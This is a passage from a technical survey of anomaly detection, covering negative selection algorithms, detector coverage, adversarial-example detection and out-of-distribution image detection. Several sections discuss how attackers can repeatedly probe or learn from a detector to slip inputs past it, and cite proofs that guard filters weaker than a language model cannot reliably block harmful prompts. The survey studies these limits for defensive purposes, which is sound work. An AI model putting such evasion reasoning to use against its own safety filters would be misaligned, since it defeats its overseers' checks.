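Coverage is an average over inputs drawn in a specified way, as in the sampled estimates for V-detector. An attacker needs only one input that passes the detector and still has the intended effect. Let h be the fraction of the attacker's candidate inputs that the detector misses. If the attacker draws candidates at random, the chance that t attempts all fail is (1 − h)ᵗ, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/h. With 99.9% coverage of these candidates, h is 0.001, so the attacker succeeds after 1,000 attempts on average,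 and within about 3,000 with 95% probability.

An attacker who learns from the system's replies may need far fewer attempts. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is correct, a thief needs at most 40 tries. An anomaly score shown to users could give an attacker similar feedback. Hiding the scores and limiting attempts can therefore improve security even if the detector's coverage stays the same.

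The classic defence, which Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1994, is to give each site its own secret detectors. If k sites each miss a fraction h of inputs, and their misses are independent, a fraction hᵏ gets past all of them. For h = 10% and k = 5, this is 1 in 100,000.

This protects against one attack succeeding everywhere, but the attack could still succeed somewhere, with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ, or 41% in this example. A single service could instead run all five detectors on each input and block it if any raises an alarm. An attack would then have to pass all five, but false alarms would also become more common. If each detector independently flags 1% of normal inputs by mistake, together they flag 4.9%.

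In practice, the misses are not fully independent. Suppose each detector misses 10% of inputs, including the same 2% that every detector misses, and the rest of its misses are independent. Five detectors together still miss slightly more than 2% of inputs, about 2,000 times the estimate for independent misses. Adding more detectors cannot reduce this below 2%.

Some shared misses are unavoidable. Sites that use the same self set, representation and matching rule have identical holes, and differ only in the misses caused by drawing too few detectors. An attacker who knows the rule and has similar normal data may be able to work out many of the holes without knowing any site's detectors. Using different representations can move the holes, but it did not significantly improve average performance in Glickman and colleagues' LISYS experiment. The total variation bound still applies, because any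 combination of detectors is itself a detector. If a harmful request is identical to an ordinary one, no site can tell them apart without other information.

### Detecting altered inputs and classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial example is closely linked to classifying it correctly, even though detection only requires flagging that something is wrong.

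Tramèr considers a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never deliberately rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the original system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
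2. If it rejects the image, search within distance ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

If the original system is robust on an image, the search always succeeds for an altered version of that image, because the unaltered image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered one, so its label must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

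The search may be too slow to run, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits current robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does. An impressive result for a detector therefore implies an equally impressive result for a slow classifier.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available at the time. One detector reportedly achieved 75% robust accuracy on a standard set of small images at a distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

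Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε, so allowing a system to reject inputs can roughly double the distance it withstands. The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Such measures suit small changes to pixels but not jailbreaks, which can reword a request completely.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

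Even when harmful prompts differ statistically from normal ones, finding the difference may take too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved that this can happen with filters that inspect a prompt before a language model receives it. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

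Unlike the total variation bound, this limit applies only to filters that lack the computing time to separate the two sources. The sources do differ, because the model in the proof can recognise the harmful prompts. The result covers filters trained on known attacks as well as detectors trained only on normal data.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every deployed model behaves this way. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is more realistic, because companies usually choose small guard models to limit cost and delay. The theorem would not apply to a guard as powerful as the main model, but developers would then have to make sure that the guard itself was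 safe.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that a perfect guardrail cannot be guaranteed in general, even if the guard is itself a language model. It also points out that guardrails can still be effective, and can enforce some policies exactly. For example, a program can block every message that contains a phrase from a fixed list, but it cannot ensure that the list covers every harmful request.

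## Controlled tests on strings, tables and network traffic

How well negative selection works in practice depends on where normal and anomalous inputs lie, so only experiments can show it. Published results conflict. Studies from 2001 and 2006 concluded that the method is impractical or unsuitable, while a 2012 comparison found it slightly better on average than several established methods.

### A thousand detectors on network traffic

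In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley applied string detectors to recorded network traffic. They encoded each connection as a string of 33 digits, one for each field, such as duration or number of packets. Each digit stood for the range that the field's value fell in. Their self set was 154 connections from local computers to outside mail servers, and they held back another 38 to measure false alarms. Their non-self data were 500 random strings and traffic recorded during four simulated attacks.

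The formulas of Forrest and colleagues suggested a short matching window. With r = 4, 955 random candidates should have yielded 535 detectors, enough to catch 80% of anomalies, but the program did not find a single valid detector in a day. Kim and Bentley therefore raised r to 9. The program then took about 72 seconds to find each detector, and they ran it for 20 hours to collect 1,000.

These detectors caught 14% to 16% of the connections recorded during the attacks and 2.3% of the random strings, but they also flagged 12.6% of the unseen normal connections. Kim and Bentley estimated that catching 80% of anomalies would require 643,775,165 detectors, which their 400 MHz computer would need about 1,429 years to generate. The estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error, because their formula gives about 71 million detectors for these settings, which would take about 160 years to generate.

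Neither number is a good guide, since the formula assumes random strings and does not fit Kim and Bentley's data. It predicts that the 154 self strings would rule out three or four candidates in a million, but they ruled out about 62%. This may be because Kim and Bentley divided the values into ranges that each contained the same number of records. If 80% of connections have the value zero in some field, eight of its ten ranges contain nothing but zero, and a random detector matches a zero in that field 80% of the time instead of 10%.

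More detectors probably would not have helped either. Going from 100 detectors to 1,000 raised the detection rate for each attack by four to five percentage points, but it also raised false alarms by almost five points. Kim and Bentley suggest that their normal and attack data may overlap. Some of the traffic recorded during an attack may have been ordinary mail, which a detector should not flag.

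Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should have a smaller role. It could filter out detectors that match normal data, while clonal selection, an evolutionary process that copies and mutates successful detectors, generates effective ones.

### V-detector against statistical methods

Stibor compared V-detector, which covers the space around normal data with balls, to three other methods that learn only from normal data: the one-class support vector machine (SVM), the Parzen-window estimator, and the nearest-neighbour rule with the self radius as its threshold. The Parzen-window estimator places a small bell curve on each normal example and adds the curves up to estimate the density.

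Two of the data sets had only four measurements per example. One was Iris, with 50 flowers from each of three species, and the other contained 194 usable blood samples from carriers and non-carriers of a rare genetic disorder. For the results below, each method learned from a random half of the normal class, then classified the whole data set. Stibor took V-detector's results from Ji and Dasgupta. Each table cell gives the percentage of anomalies caught, followed by the percentage of normal examples flagged.

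| Normal class | V-detector | Nearest neighbour | One-class SVM | Parzen windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris *setosa* | 100.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 5.7 | 100.0 / 3.8 |
| Iris *versicolor* | 88.3 / 8.4 | 92.0 / 3.8 | 90.8 / 8.6 | 79.4 / 3.2 |
| Iris *virginica* | 93.6 / 13.2 | 93.7 / 10.0 | 78.6 / 9.6 | 80.2 / 11.6 |
| Blood of non-carriers | 42.9 / 1.1 | 72.4 / 4.6 | 38.6 / 6.5 | 61.8 / 12.7 |

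Stibor concludes that V-detector and the nearest-neighbour rule did better than the statistical methods on these small data sets. For V-detector, this is reasonable on Iris but less clear on the blood samples, where it raised very few false alarms but missed more than half of the carriers. The SVM did much better when its kernel, the function it uses to compare examples, was linear. It then caught 66% of carriers at a false-alarm rate of 6%. Whether that is preferable to V-detector's result depends on how serious a false alarm is.

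The table also understates the false-alarm rates of the two distance-based methods on new data. Half of the normal examples in the test were training examples, which these methods cannot flag. Their false-alarm rates on unseen examples are therefore twice those in the table, or about 26% for V-detector on *virginica*.

In the high-dimensional test mentioned earlier, V-detector usually stopped after placing one or two detectors. The test used KDD Cup 1999, a collection of network connections described by 41 features. Stibor drew 20 random samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and trained every method on all the normal connections in a sample.

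| Method | Attacks caught | Normal connections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| V-detector, at six self radii | 0.65% to 2.66% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour, at the same radii | 99.99% to 100% | 0% |
| One-class SVM | 99.78% to 99.87% | 0.05% to 4.95% |
| Parzen windows | 99.93% | 0% |

At its best radius, V-detector caught 2.66% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 8.35 points, so a few runs must have caught many attacks while most caught almost none.

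The test was easy, which makes the other methods' near-perfect scores less impressive. Every normal connection in the test was also in the training data, so the nearest-neighbour rule could not raise a false alarm. It did just as well with a radius of 0.000005, at which it flags almost anything except a copy of a stored connection. The attacks were also very uniform. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic, made up 98.9% of them. A typical sample contained only about 11 cases of unauthorised access from a remote machine, so a detector could miss them all and still catch more than 99.9% of attacks.

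*Is negative selection appropriate for anomaly detection?* (2005) also reports that ball detectors and the nearest-neighbour rule needed examples of both normal and anomalous data to reach high accuracy, whereas the one-class SVM needed only normal data. For example, Stibor's method for finding a good self radius tries many values and checks them against known anomalies.

However, the SVM's results also depend on its settings. On *versicolor*, it caught 50% of anomalies with a linear kernel and 91% with a radial one, at similar false-alarm rates of 10% and 9%. Someone with only normal data could not have known which kernel was better.

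Stibor concluded that negative selection is not appropriate for anomaly detection or network intrusion detection. The KDD results support this conclusion for V-detector on data with many dimensions. They provide little evidence about string detectors, which Stibor left out of this comparison and rejected mainly because of their holes and the computation they seemed to require.

### Complete detector sets on sequences

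*A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) was the first evaluation of string detectors to use the efficient algorithms, which classify inputs as the complete detector set would. It compared r-chunk and r-contiguous detectors with methods based on kernels, finite automata and the frequencies of short sequences (n-grams) on 14 real-world data sets. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than all of these methods. Textor concluded that the common view of negative selection as uncompetitive may be wrong.

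A slightly better average can hide large differences between data sets. *Weighted Negative Selection* (Lucassen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Textor, gives a separate score for each of ten public sets of sequences. In five sets, the normal sequences are proteins from one family and the anomalies are proteins from other families. The other five contain system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and the anomalies come from programs under attack. Lucassen compared negative selection with a simple program that scores a sequence by how often its n-grams occur in the normal data. The table shows the AUROC for n-grams of six symbols.

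| Data | Negative selection | n-gram frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Five protein families, average | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| System calls, snd-cert | 0.956 | 0.935 |
| System calls, snd-unm | 0.857 | 0.967 |
| System calls, bsm-week1 | 0.642 | 0.634 |
| System calls, bsm-week2 | 0.774 | 0.726 |
| System calls, bsm-week3 | 0.815 | 0.875 |

Across all ten sets, negative selection averages 0.899 and the frequency program 0.908. Both score close to perfect on the protein sets, so those sets hardly distinguish the two.

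The similarity is not surprising, because each negative selection detector matched exactly one six-symbol n-gram. The anomaly score was therefore just the share of a sequence's n-grams that never occurred in the normal data. The frequency program also used how often each n-gram occurred. This made little difference on most of these sets, but it seems to have helped a lot on snd-unm.

The length of the n-grams mattered much more than the choice of program. On one protein family, HCV, negative selection scored 0.54 with n-grams of two symbols and 0.99 with three. Proteins use 20 amino acids, which form only 400 possible pairs. The normal data probably contained nearly all of these pairs, leaving almost none to serve as detectors. The frequency program still scored 0.97 with pairs, because it can use pairs that are rare in the normal data as well as those that are absent.

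Weighting detectors lets negative selection use frequencies. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* reports that weights can be crucial for performance on simple problems. Lucassen's results are more mixed. With pairs, weights raised the HCV score from 0.54 to 0.97, but with six-symbol n-grams they lowered the bsm-week2 score from 0.77 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

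### Why the experiments disagree

Stibor's KDD test separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the data fairly well. V-detector and the nearest-neighbour rule used the same normal points, distances and radii, yet V-detector caught under 3% of attacks while the nearest-neighbour rule caught nearly all of them. The features therefore contained enough information to find these attacks, and V-detector failed because of how it placed its balls and its stopping rule.

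The gap between Kim and Bentley's results and Textor's is harder to explain because their methods differed in several ways. Kim and Bentley used 1,000 random detectors and a yes-or-no verdict, while Textor used complete detector sets and software that can grade inputs by the number of matching detectors. The computation that stopped Kim and Bentley is now practical. Building an automaton from their 154 strings would take about 460,000 steps by the bound for r-chunk detectors, which is well under a second on a modern computer.

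How the data is represented probably matters too. The works that Textor cites include a database of protein families, recordings of system calls and *Moby-Dick*. In all of these, neighbouring symbols are related, so a short window captures something meaningful. In Kim and Bentley's strings, the order of the 33 fields was a design choice, and a window of nine fields cannot link the first field to the last. Kim and Bentley themselves argued that the r-contiguous rule is too simple to capture how events in network traffic relate.

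Testing a complete detector set on Kim and Bentley's data would show how much of their failure came from having too few detectors. A complete set might well raise more false alarms, because the self set has only 154 examples. Many new mail connections would contain a nine-field window that the self set lacks, and a complete set would flag all of them.

### Distinguishing English from Xhosa

In *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) examined why negative selection can generalise. T cells meet only a fraction of the body's own protein fragments in the thymus, so the team asked whether the surviving cells would still react less to those they had not met than to foreign ones. They first used text, where the results are easier to interpret.

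Each input was a six-character string from a book, using the 26 letters and an underscore for spaces and punctuation. The candidate detectors were all 27⁶ possible strings, about 387 million. Detectors matched inputs under the r-contiguous rule, with t in place of r.

The program deleted every detector that reacted to any of its English training strings. There were always fewer than 1,000 of these strings, and 500 of them fill about a page. Wortel and colleagues then presented 50 new English strings and 50 strings in Xhosa, a South African language, and counted how many of the remaining detectors reacted to each. They examined the 10 strings with the most reactions. If the detectors could not tell the languages apart, about half of those would be Xhosa.

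With t = 3, most of these strings were Xhosa. The languages differed in how many detectors reacted, but many detectors also reacted to unseen English, so a program that raised an alarm at any single match would flag a lot of ordinary English. The measure covers only the most anomalous tenth of the strings, so it does not show how well the detectors separated the rest.

To explain the result, Wortel and colleagues drew a graph in which two strings are neighbours if at least five in every million of the original detectors react to both. With t = 3, this happens exactly when the strings share three characters in the same place. For example, "the_sh" and "the_wh" are neighbours. About 51 detectors per million react to both because those detectors start with "the". The strings also share "he_", which adds more detectors.

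Concordance is the average share of a string's neighbours that come from the same language. It was 0.81 for English and Xhosa, and 0.5 when Wortel and colleagues split English strings into two random groups, as expected for groups that do not differ. When concordance is high, deleting the detectors for one English string mostly removes detectors for other English strings, including unseen ones, and leaves those for Xhosa in place.

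The threshold t determines whether this can happen:

- With t = 6, a detector reacts only to an exact copy of itself. A training set of 800 strings deletes at most 800 of the 387 million detectors, and none of these would have reacted to any other string. The program therefore learns nothing about unseen English.
- With t = 1, a single shared character in the same place is enough, so a detector reacts to about 20% of random strings. English and Xhosa strings are then neighbours of each other, and training often deletes every detector.
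- With t = 3, detectors react to several related strings, but most of those strings belong to the same language.

The foreign language also had to differ enough from English for the program to detect it. When Wortel and colleagues repeated the test with other languages, discrimination rose almost linearly with concordance (correlation 0.987). Medieval English was much harder to distinguish from modern English than Xhosa was. After training on strings from *Moby-Dick*, the program could not tell new strings from the book apart from strings in an English Bible.

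The two books have very different subjects and styles, but six-character strings do not reveal this.

### Choosing less redundant training examples

Wortel and colleagues applied the same program to peptides, short fragments of proteins. They used the six amino acids that T cell receptors mainly touch, and set t to 4. With these settings, a detector reacted to about one in 55,000 peptides, close to an experimental estimate of one in 30,000 for real T cells. The normal peptides came from human proteins and the foreign ones from eight pathogens, including HIV, the malaria parasite and the hepatitis B virus.

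Distinguishing HIV peptides from human ones was much harder than distinguishing languages. Concordance was barely higher than for two random groups of human peptides and well below that for modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides had many human neighbours, and none had a neighbour from HIV. After training on random human peptides, the detectors reacted only slightly more to HIV peptides than to unseen human ones, even with a large training set.

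Random training sets are inefficient because many human peptides resemble each other, and including two peptides that delete the same detectors adds almost nothing. A random set also misses many peptides that resemble few others, so the detectors for those survive. Wortel and colleagues therefore computed training sets that deleted as many different self-reactive detectors as possible. These sets substantially improved discrimination between human and HIV peptides with t = 4, but not with t = 3, where each detector reacts to too many peptides.

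The thymus cannot carry out such a computation, so they also tried a simpler rule that favoured peptides with many rare amino acids when drawing the training set. These peptides tend to have fewer neighbours, and favouring them improved discrimination for all eight pathogens.

This worked even when the "foreign" peptides were a random sample of human ones, probably because many of the unusual human peptides were already in the training set. Those left for the test were mostly common types that closely resembled peptides in the training set, while the "foreign" sample still contained unusual ones.

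The finding suggests that when a self set is limited in size, developers should remove near-duplicates and include unusual normal examples. The benefit may be smaller for a chatbot, because developers can pick the unusual members from a finite list of human proteins but have no such list of the questions users will ask.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Stibor complained in 2006 that researchers kept comparing one version of negative selection with another instead of with established methods. *Negative Selection Algorithm for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) tests a version with ball detectors against 11 classical methods on 17 tables of data. The classical methods include nearest neighbours, local density and isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits of the data can isolate.

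Unlike in the usual task, the training data already contain the anomalies, without labels. The program treats all the data as normal and places ball-shaped detectors in the space around the examples, so that no detector covers an example. It then draws 100 random points close to each example and counts how many fall inside a detector. An isolated example has more empty space around it, so more of its points fall inside detectors. The program combines the votes of twenty sets of detectors to get the result.

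Negative selection ranked first of the 12 methods on average accuracy, AUROC and recall, the share of anomalies caught. It had the best AUROC on seven of the 17 tables. But it ranked sixth on precision, the share of flagged examples that are anomalies, and eighth on Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance. It therefore caught many anomalies partly by flagging more of the normal examples as well.

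The comparison may also favour negative selection. The study tried 36 combinations of settings on each table, and choosing the best requires labels, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to need. Other settings reduced accuracy by about 4% on average, but by as much as 31% on one table. The study left out deep-learning methods. It also left out the one-class SVM, which took too long to run, although it reports that the SVM was not competitive on the tables where it finished.

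*An evaluation of an artificial immune system based approach to anomaly detection* (2026) adds a second kind of receptor to detectors that monitor computer programs and reports that this improves their accuracy. For data in tables, the 2024 study suggests that negative selection is a reasonable candidate among classical methods, but it does not establish how the method compares with the best current ones.

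## Detectors in front of image classifiers

An image classifier gives every picture a label, even when the picture shows something absent from its training data. A detector placed before or after the classifier could hold such pictures back. Researchers have rarely tested negative selection for this purpose, and only on small samples, so most of the evidence comes from other detectors trained only on normal data.

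### Direct tests of negative selection

In their review, Gupta and Dasgupta cite only four works on computer vision, and describe them as object classification. In the same year, they tested negative selection against adversarial images and reported, in *Using Negative Detectors for Identifying Adversarial Data Manipulation in Machine Learning* (2021), that it could detect a wide range of them without prior examples. Gupta's dissertation, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks* (2021), gives details of this work.

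Gupta's detector checks whether an image fits the label the classifier gave it. If the classifier labels an image as the digit 0, a small neural network turns the image into a list of features. The program rejects the image if these features fall inside any of the balls that V-detector generated to cover feature values unlike those of 1,000 genuine zeros. Every class has its own features and balls, so the program can reject an image that is unusual for a zero even if it would be normal for another digit.

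The table shows results for images that the classifier labelled as 0. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The first two attacks add relatively strong noise, the third changes selected pixels, and the last two search for very small changes.

| Attack | V-detector | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
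| Projected gradient descent | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Saliency map | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

V-detector was the most consistent of the three, but its scores fell sharply on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. For aeroplanes and dogs, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 against projected gradient descent, and 0.63 and 0.62 against the saliency map attack. Gupta reports testing on 200 clean and 200 altered images per class, so a program that flags every image would score 0.67. Gupta attributes the decline to the features.

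Other results in the dissertation are hard to interpret. A later table gives scores for four other CIFAR-10 classes and two classes of larger photographs from ImageNet. For the four gradient-based attacks, 20 of its 24 scores are identical to those in the earlier table for digits, aeroplanes and dogs, which suggests a copying error. Gupta also concludes that V-detector consistently outperformed about twenty other outlier detectors, but angle-based outlier detection scored higher in all six comparisons shown.

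Gupta argues that an attacker cannot easily adapt to the system because it regenerates its detectors as it accepts new inputs, and reports one failed attempt to build an adaptive attack. A single failed attempt by the defence's own designer is weak evidence that the defence is secure. Overall, these tests show that V-detector can separate altered digits from clean ones in a suitable feature space, but they give little reason to use it on photographs.

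### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Density estimation seems a natural alternative for images, because modern generative models can learn the density of very complicated data. One type, the normalizing flow, turns random noise into images through reversible steps, so it can calculate any image's density exactly. A detector could then flag images with low density, also called likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that using a generative model's likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained a flow model called Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood it gave to others in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The image sets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing).

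| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference was 1.075 bits per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of each image. The density of a typical house number was therefore about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

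A standard formula helps explain the numbers. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits the expected likelihood into two parts. For foreign images with distribution Q and a model with distribution P:

average of −log p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the foreign images, which is low if they are simple and predictable. KL(Q‖P) measures how much the model's distribution differs from theirs, and is never negative. A model trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is probably no higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model encodes them in 2.389, so the KL term is at least about 0.33 bits. But the same model uses 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs, because they are much more complex. The KL term is too small to cancel out this difference in complexity.

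Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the problem came from the term in a flow's density that accounts for how much the flow stretches space. But the problem remained when they used a flow that stretches space equally everywhere. For such flows, they could explain the difference by the mean and variance of the pixel values and the curvature of the model's density. Images that vary little can lie closer to the peak of the density than the training images do.

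A model can assign a very high density to house numbers yet never generate one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the geometry of many dimensions explains this. In a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in each of 3,072 directions, nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at that distance, but the region around the centre has so little volume that almost no samples fall there. The region where samples do fall is called the typical set.

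Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, apply a similar argument to simple images that vary in fewer directions than the training images. Their example is a three-dimensional model with two clusters. The normal cluster has width σ in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third, while the foreign cluster has width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If σ is 1 and ε is 0.0001, the density at the foreign cluster's centre is about ten times that at the normal cluster's centre, even though the model draws only one sample in a thousand from the foreign cluster. They therefore accept an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it extends in enough directions.

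This explains how a model can give images a high density without generating samples like them, but not why it does so for house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that flows mainly capture relationships between neighbouring pixels, which unrelated images can share. *Resultant* notes that differences in image complexity cannot explain cases where both sets of images are equally complex, and calls the failure unresolved.

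Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image before measuring its likelihood, with stronger distortion for images less similar to a stored collection of normal images. Normal images then receive higher likelihoods than anomalous ones, as expected. The method still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of its success comes from the comparison with stored images.

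### Testing whether an image is typical

If normal images have a characteristic likelihood, a detector should flag values that are too high as well as values that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for a batch of M images. It calculates

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, the program repeatedly draws batches of the same size from normal images that it kept out of training, and finds a value that only about 1% of these batches exceed.

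The typicality test cannot detect foreign images whose typical set lies inside the model's own. It also reduces each image to its likelihood, so a foreign image with an ordinary likelihood passes. Larger batches give a steadier average, but this doesn't help a classifier that must process images one at a time (batch size M = 1).

In *Forte*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with single-image versions of several others. The normal images came from CIFAR-10. The anomalous images came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, and CelebA, which contains faces. The table gives the AUROC.

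| Method | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.520 | 0.914 | 0.065 |
| Typicality test | 0.548 | 0.848 | 0.870 |
| DoSE | 0.569 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Forte | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

An AUROC of 0.065 means that when a house number was compared with a normal image, likelihood rated the house number as more normal 93.5% of the time. Reversing the score would fix this case but make the method fail on faces. The typicality test does much better than likelihood on house numbers and slightly worse on faces. DoSE (density of states estimation) uses the generative model to compute several statistics for each image, then checks how common those values are among normal images. It does well on both house numbers and faces. None of the three methods does much better than guessing on CIFAR-100, whose images have similar pixels to the normal ones but different content.

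### Judging an image by its neighbours

Forte replaces the generative model with three existing encoders, which turn images into embeddings. CLIP learned from images with captions, ViT-MSN learned to match partly hidden views of the same image, and DINOv2 learned by having one network imitate another. None requires category labels for the normal images.

For each encoder, Forte gives every image a "neighbour distance", which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. It then calculates four statistics for a test image:

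- Precision records whether the test image lies within the neighbour distance of any reference image.
- Density counts how many reference images have the test image within their neighbour distance.
- Recall counts how many reference images lie within the test image's own neighbour distance.
- Coverage records whether the nearest reference image is closer than the test image's neighbour distance.

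Forte's precision statistic works almost the same way as V-detector's self balls, except that each ball's radius depends on how crowded its surroundings are. Forte sets aside some normal images to learn the usual values of its four statistics, then flags test images with unusual values.

Recall and coverage depend on the other test images, because these determine the test image's neighbour distance. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Forte a comparison between two samples, but consider it unproblematic in production, where the inputs are a mixture of normal and foreign images. But it could matter a lot when anomalies are rare. In a benchmark with thousands of house numbers, each has other house numbers nearby, so its neighbour distance is short and no CIFAR-10 image lies within it. A single house number among ordinary photographs would have only those photographs as neighbours,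 so its neighbour distance would be long. Reference images could easily lie within that distance, so recall and coverage could look normal. Precision and density would still work, but the benchmark results may overstate how well Forte detects an isolated foreign image.

### Near and far images

Ganguly and colleagues also tested Forte with ImageNet-1k, photographs in 1,000 categories, as the normal data. They compared its results with the best published results for methods that rely on a trained classifier. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR@95.

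| Foreign images | Type | ViT-B with RMDS | DINOv2 with MLS | Forte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.961 / 19.5% | 0.984 / 5.6% | 0.997 / 0.6% |
| Texture | Far | 0.894 / 37.2% | 0.918 / 34.0% | 0.980 / 5.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.923 / 29.6% | 0.956 / 16.9% | 0.967 / 11.8% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.873 / 46.2% | 0.884 / 41.0% | 0.983 / 5.2% |
| SSB-Hard | Near | 0.729 / 84.5% | 0.773 / 72.9% | 0.950 / 22.3% |

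Both classifier-based methods did worse on the two near sets than on any far set. Forte greatly reduced the difference, and did better on NINCO than on OpenImage-O. On SSB-Hard, however, it flagged more than a fifth of normal images when set to catch 95% of foreign ones.

Near images are harder to detect because they share most of their features with normal ones, so the two distributions overlap more. In another experiment, Ganguly and colleagues varied the similarity directly by altering photographs of golden retrievers with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then measured how well Forte separated the altered images from real photographs. At the weakest setting, 0.3, the altered images stayed close to the originals and the AUROC was only 0.68. It rose to 0.83 at 0.5, 0.94 at 0.7 and 0.98 at the maximum setting.

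Combining encoders also helped mainly with near images. In a further test, the normal images were cars and similar vehicles, the near images were trucks and vans, and the far images were various cats. Each encoder alone caught 95% of the far images while flagging less than 0.5% of normal ones. To catch 95% of the near images, the best single encoder, CLIP, flagged 61% of normal images, while CLIP and DINOv2 together flagged 27%. One encoder may therefore pick up differences from normal images that another misses. The paper lists minivans among both the normal and the near vehicles, and unless this is a mistake, no detector could have separated the minivans in the two groups.

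A detector need not reject every image that differs from the reference photographs. Forte reached an AUROC of 0.94 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, and 0.82 on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs. Ganguly and colleagues count these as successes, but a classifier may still recognise a drawing of a dog correctly. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the originals, the AUROC was only 0.59, which is preferable to a high score if the aim is to let ordinary new photographs through.

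Fitting Forte requires no foreign images, but its encoders were trained on very large image collections, which probably included many of the things these benchmarks treat as foreign. It may perform worse on images unlike anything in those collections, such as scans from a new medical device. *Trust The Typical*, which shares two authors with Forte, later extended the method to text.

### Features that answer a different question

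The table includes two classifier-based methods. The maximum logit score (MLS) flags an image if the classifier does not strongly favour any label. The relative Mahalanobis distance score (RMDS) flags an image if its internal features lie far from those of the training images.

*Position* argues that both approaches measure the wrong thing. A cat-dog classifier can be uncertain about a perfectly normal photograph of a dog that looks like a cat, yet confident about the aeroplane mentioned earlier. Distance between features has a similar problem, because an unusual dog may lie far from the other dogs and the aeroplane may lie close to them. The paper argues that these errors are irreducible, and that the underlying problem remains even with larger models, more data, combinations of the two scores, better estimates of the model's uncertainty, or training on examples of outliers.

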